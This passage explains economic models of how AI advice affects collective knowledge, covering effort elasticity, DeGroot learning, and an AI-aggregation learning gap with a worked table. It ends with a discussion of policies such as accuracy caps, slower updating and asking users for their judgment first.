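Whether this decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. The critical value is 4. When *X* is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of *X*. If *X* falls to a quarter of its level, the effort needed falls to a sixteenth and the reward halves. With an elasticity of 4, halving the reward also cuts effort to a sixteenth, so effort falls as fast as the amount needed. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to a quarter, which is more than needed, so knowledge recovers, but with an elasticity of 6 it falls to 1/64, which is too little, and knowledge keeps falling.

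Below an elasticity of 4, better AI advice lowers a community's general knowledge, but the level settles above zero. Above 4, a community keeps its general knowledge only if it starts above a threshold, and otherwise loses all of it. More precise AI advice raises that threshold, and beyond a critical precision no starting amount is enough.

With an elasticity of 4, a 10% drop in the reward would cut effort by about a third, which is a strong response. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the real figure. They suggest that effort responds less in professions with compulsory training, such as medicine. Casual fact-checking may respond much more, because people can skip it. The paper cites studies in which activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow and on parts of Wikipedia fell as people turned to ChatGPT. These declines fit the model but don't show how elastic effort is.

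#### Why welfare can peak at an intermediate accuracy

Improving advice helps less once it is already good, while each loss of general knowledge does more harm when little is left. In an invented example, a decision succeeds only if someone gets both the general and the personal part right. Without AI, people get the general part right 90% of the time and the personal part 60%, so 54% of decisions succeed. A fairly accurate AI might change these rates to 80% and 80%, raising success to 64%. A very accurate one might change them to 50% and 95%, lowering success to 47.5%.

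The peak can occur even when elasticity is below 4. When elasticity is above 4, the best precision may be close to the level that causes collapse. In very large communities, it is more than 80% of that level, according to the paper's formulas.

These results assume that personal advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge, and that people's effort is hard to replace as a source of that knowledge. If AI produces some of this knowledge itself, for example by finding proofs that a computer can check, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, although better personal advice still reduces it. If AI also becomes much better at pooling what people know, general knowledge may not decline. The results also depend on how strongly people's effort affects general knowledge. If a 1% cut in effort reduced people's contribution by only 0.5%, elasticity would have to exceed 8 for the trap to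 exist.

A verdict that an additive causes cancer is general knowledge, which encourages effort in this model. The model is therefore a better argument against very precise personal advice than against verdicts on public facts. Its argument applies to those verdicts only if they replace research or discussion that would have given other people evidence.

### When an AI learns from people it has advised

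Studying an AI that learns from its own users first requires a model of how people learn from each other. In the DeGroot model, everyone starts with a numerical estimate, such as how many cancers an additive causes per million people. They then repeatedly replace it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to, usually including themselves. In a cascade, by contrast, each person answers only once.

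If everyone's views can reach everyone else and the estimates don't cycle forever, they all converge to the same weighted average of the starting estimates. A person's weight in that average is their influence. As *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains, people are influential when influential people listen to them.

In 2010 Golub and Jackson showed that, when people's starting estimates are right on average, a large group of this kind reaches the truth if and only if no single source keeps a lasting share of the influence as the group grows. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains that if people weigh all their contacts equally, this condition means nobody can have too many connections. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) reports that groups fail to reach precise estimates if someone's position is too prominent.

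For example, suppose a broadcaster and 999 listeners repeatedly update their estimates. The broadcaster averages everyone's estimates, including its own, while each listener averages only their own and the broadcaster's. The broadcaster's starting estimate gets about a third of the influence on the final result, and adding more listeners hardly changes that. If all the starting errors are independent and of similar size, the group's final error is typically about a third of one person's error. If everyone had equal influence, it would be about 3% of one person's error.

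#### The learning gap

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI to this model. The AI has no evidence of its own. It averages people's estimates, giving some people more training weight than others, and people then mix its output into their own estimates. It updates by the rule

new output = *ρ* × old output + (1 − *ρ*) × current weighted average of people's estimates

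so a low *ρ* means fast updating. The learning gap is the distance between the number everyone finally agrees on and the plain average of all the starting estimates. The AI improves learning if it makes this gap smaller.

The table applies the paper's formula to a majority group twice the size of a minority group. Two people in the same group are ten times as likely to be in contact as two people in different groups. The majority's starting estimates average 100 cancers per million and the minority's average 0, so the plain average across all people is 67.

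| | Final estimate | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78 | 11 |
| AI with 67% of training weight on the majority | 69 | 2 |
| AI with 90% of training weight on the majority | 88 | 21 |
| 67% weight, minority relies on the AI far more, fast updating | 83 | 16 |
| 67% weight, minority relies on the AI far more, slow updating | 74 | 7 |

In the second and third rows, *ρ* is 0.5 and everyone gives the AI half the weight in their estimates. In the last two rows, the majority gives the AI 10% of the weight and the minority gives it 90%, and *ρ* is 0.1 or 0.9.

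Without an AI, the majority has too much influence because its members mostly hear each other. An AI that represents both groups in proportion can correct most of this imbalance, while one trained mainly on the majority makes it worse. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, when people rely on the AI only lightly, training it mainly on the minority helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm at low or high levels.

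The last two rows show why the AI's updating speed matters. People in the minority mostly replace their own evidence with the AI's output, while people in the majority give that output little weight. An AI that updates quickly soon adopts the majority's view and presents it as everyone's, whereas one that updates slowly keeps more of its first average, which it formed from people's original evidence.

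A developer rarely knows how segregated a population is or how much each group relies on the AI. The paper therefore analyzes whether any training weights reduce the learning gap across a range of such conditions. For two fairly strongly segregated groups, a range of weights does so if the AI updates more slowly than a critical speed, but essentially none does if it updates faster.

Slow updating does no harm in this model, because nobody receives new evidence after the start and the truth never changes. In reality, an AI that updates slowly will give more outdated answers. The critical speed is therefore a reason to control what an AI learns from its users, not to stop giving it new facts.

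#### Local and global aggregators

The paper also compares one global AI with several local ones. Each of two groups has evidence about one topic, such as its own region's hospitals. A local AI learns about a topic only from the group that has evidence on that topic, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. Local AIs reduce the learning gap on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

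The assumptions favour the local AIs. The comparison assumes that someone has already identified the informed group, and that people without evidence start with an estimate of zero, which others average in as if it were evidence. The global AI must also use the same training weights for every topic. A real chatbot could rely on medical journals for one question and election offices for another, which would give it much of the local AIs' advantage. The comparison supports choosing sources by topic, which one large system may be able to do.

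### Withholding, slower updating or asking first

The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a drastic policy recommendation based on the knowledge-collapse model. It calls for a temporary moratorium on AI agents that give personal advice, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. For disputed facts, such a cap would mean deliberately giving some users worse answers, accepting a sure loss now to prevent a later loss that nobody has measured. The model also supports a safer policy, in which an AI could state its verdict and point users to the evidence and to places where they can add their own, because better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare in the model's basic version.

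Withholding a verdict is easier to defend when the user wants to learn or will face many similar questions without the AI. Even then, refusing to give a verdict without offering other help may achieve nothing. In *Althea*, the people who did well on new claims had searched for evidence themselves, and in the fractions experiment, hints seemed to do less harm than answers.

Slower updating protects *a* instead of *p*. A developer could get some of the same benefit and still keep the AI up to date by giving less weight to opinions people wrote after seeing its verdict and more to new measurements, documents and trials. Those opinions are hard to identify, because people seldom say where they got an opinion.

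There is little good evidence that asking users for their own judgment first has lasting benefits. Rani and colleagues had participants judge each item before the AI responded, and the chatbot that Jaidka and colleagues tested asked questions at every step. Neither approach improved people's judgment of new claims. A quick guess probably takes too little effort to teach people much. These guesses may still be worth collecting, because a later model can learn from judgments recorded before the verdict without learning from its own answers.
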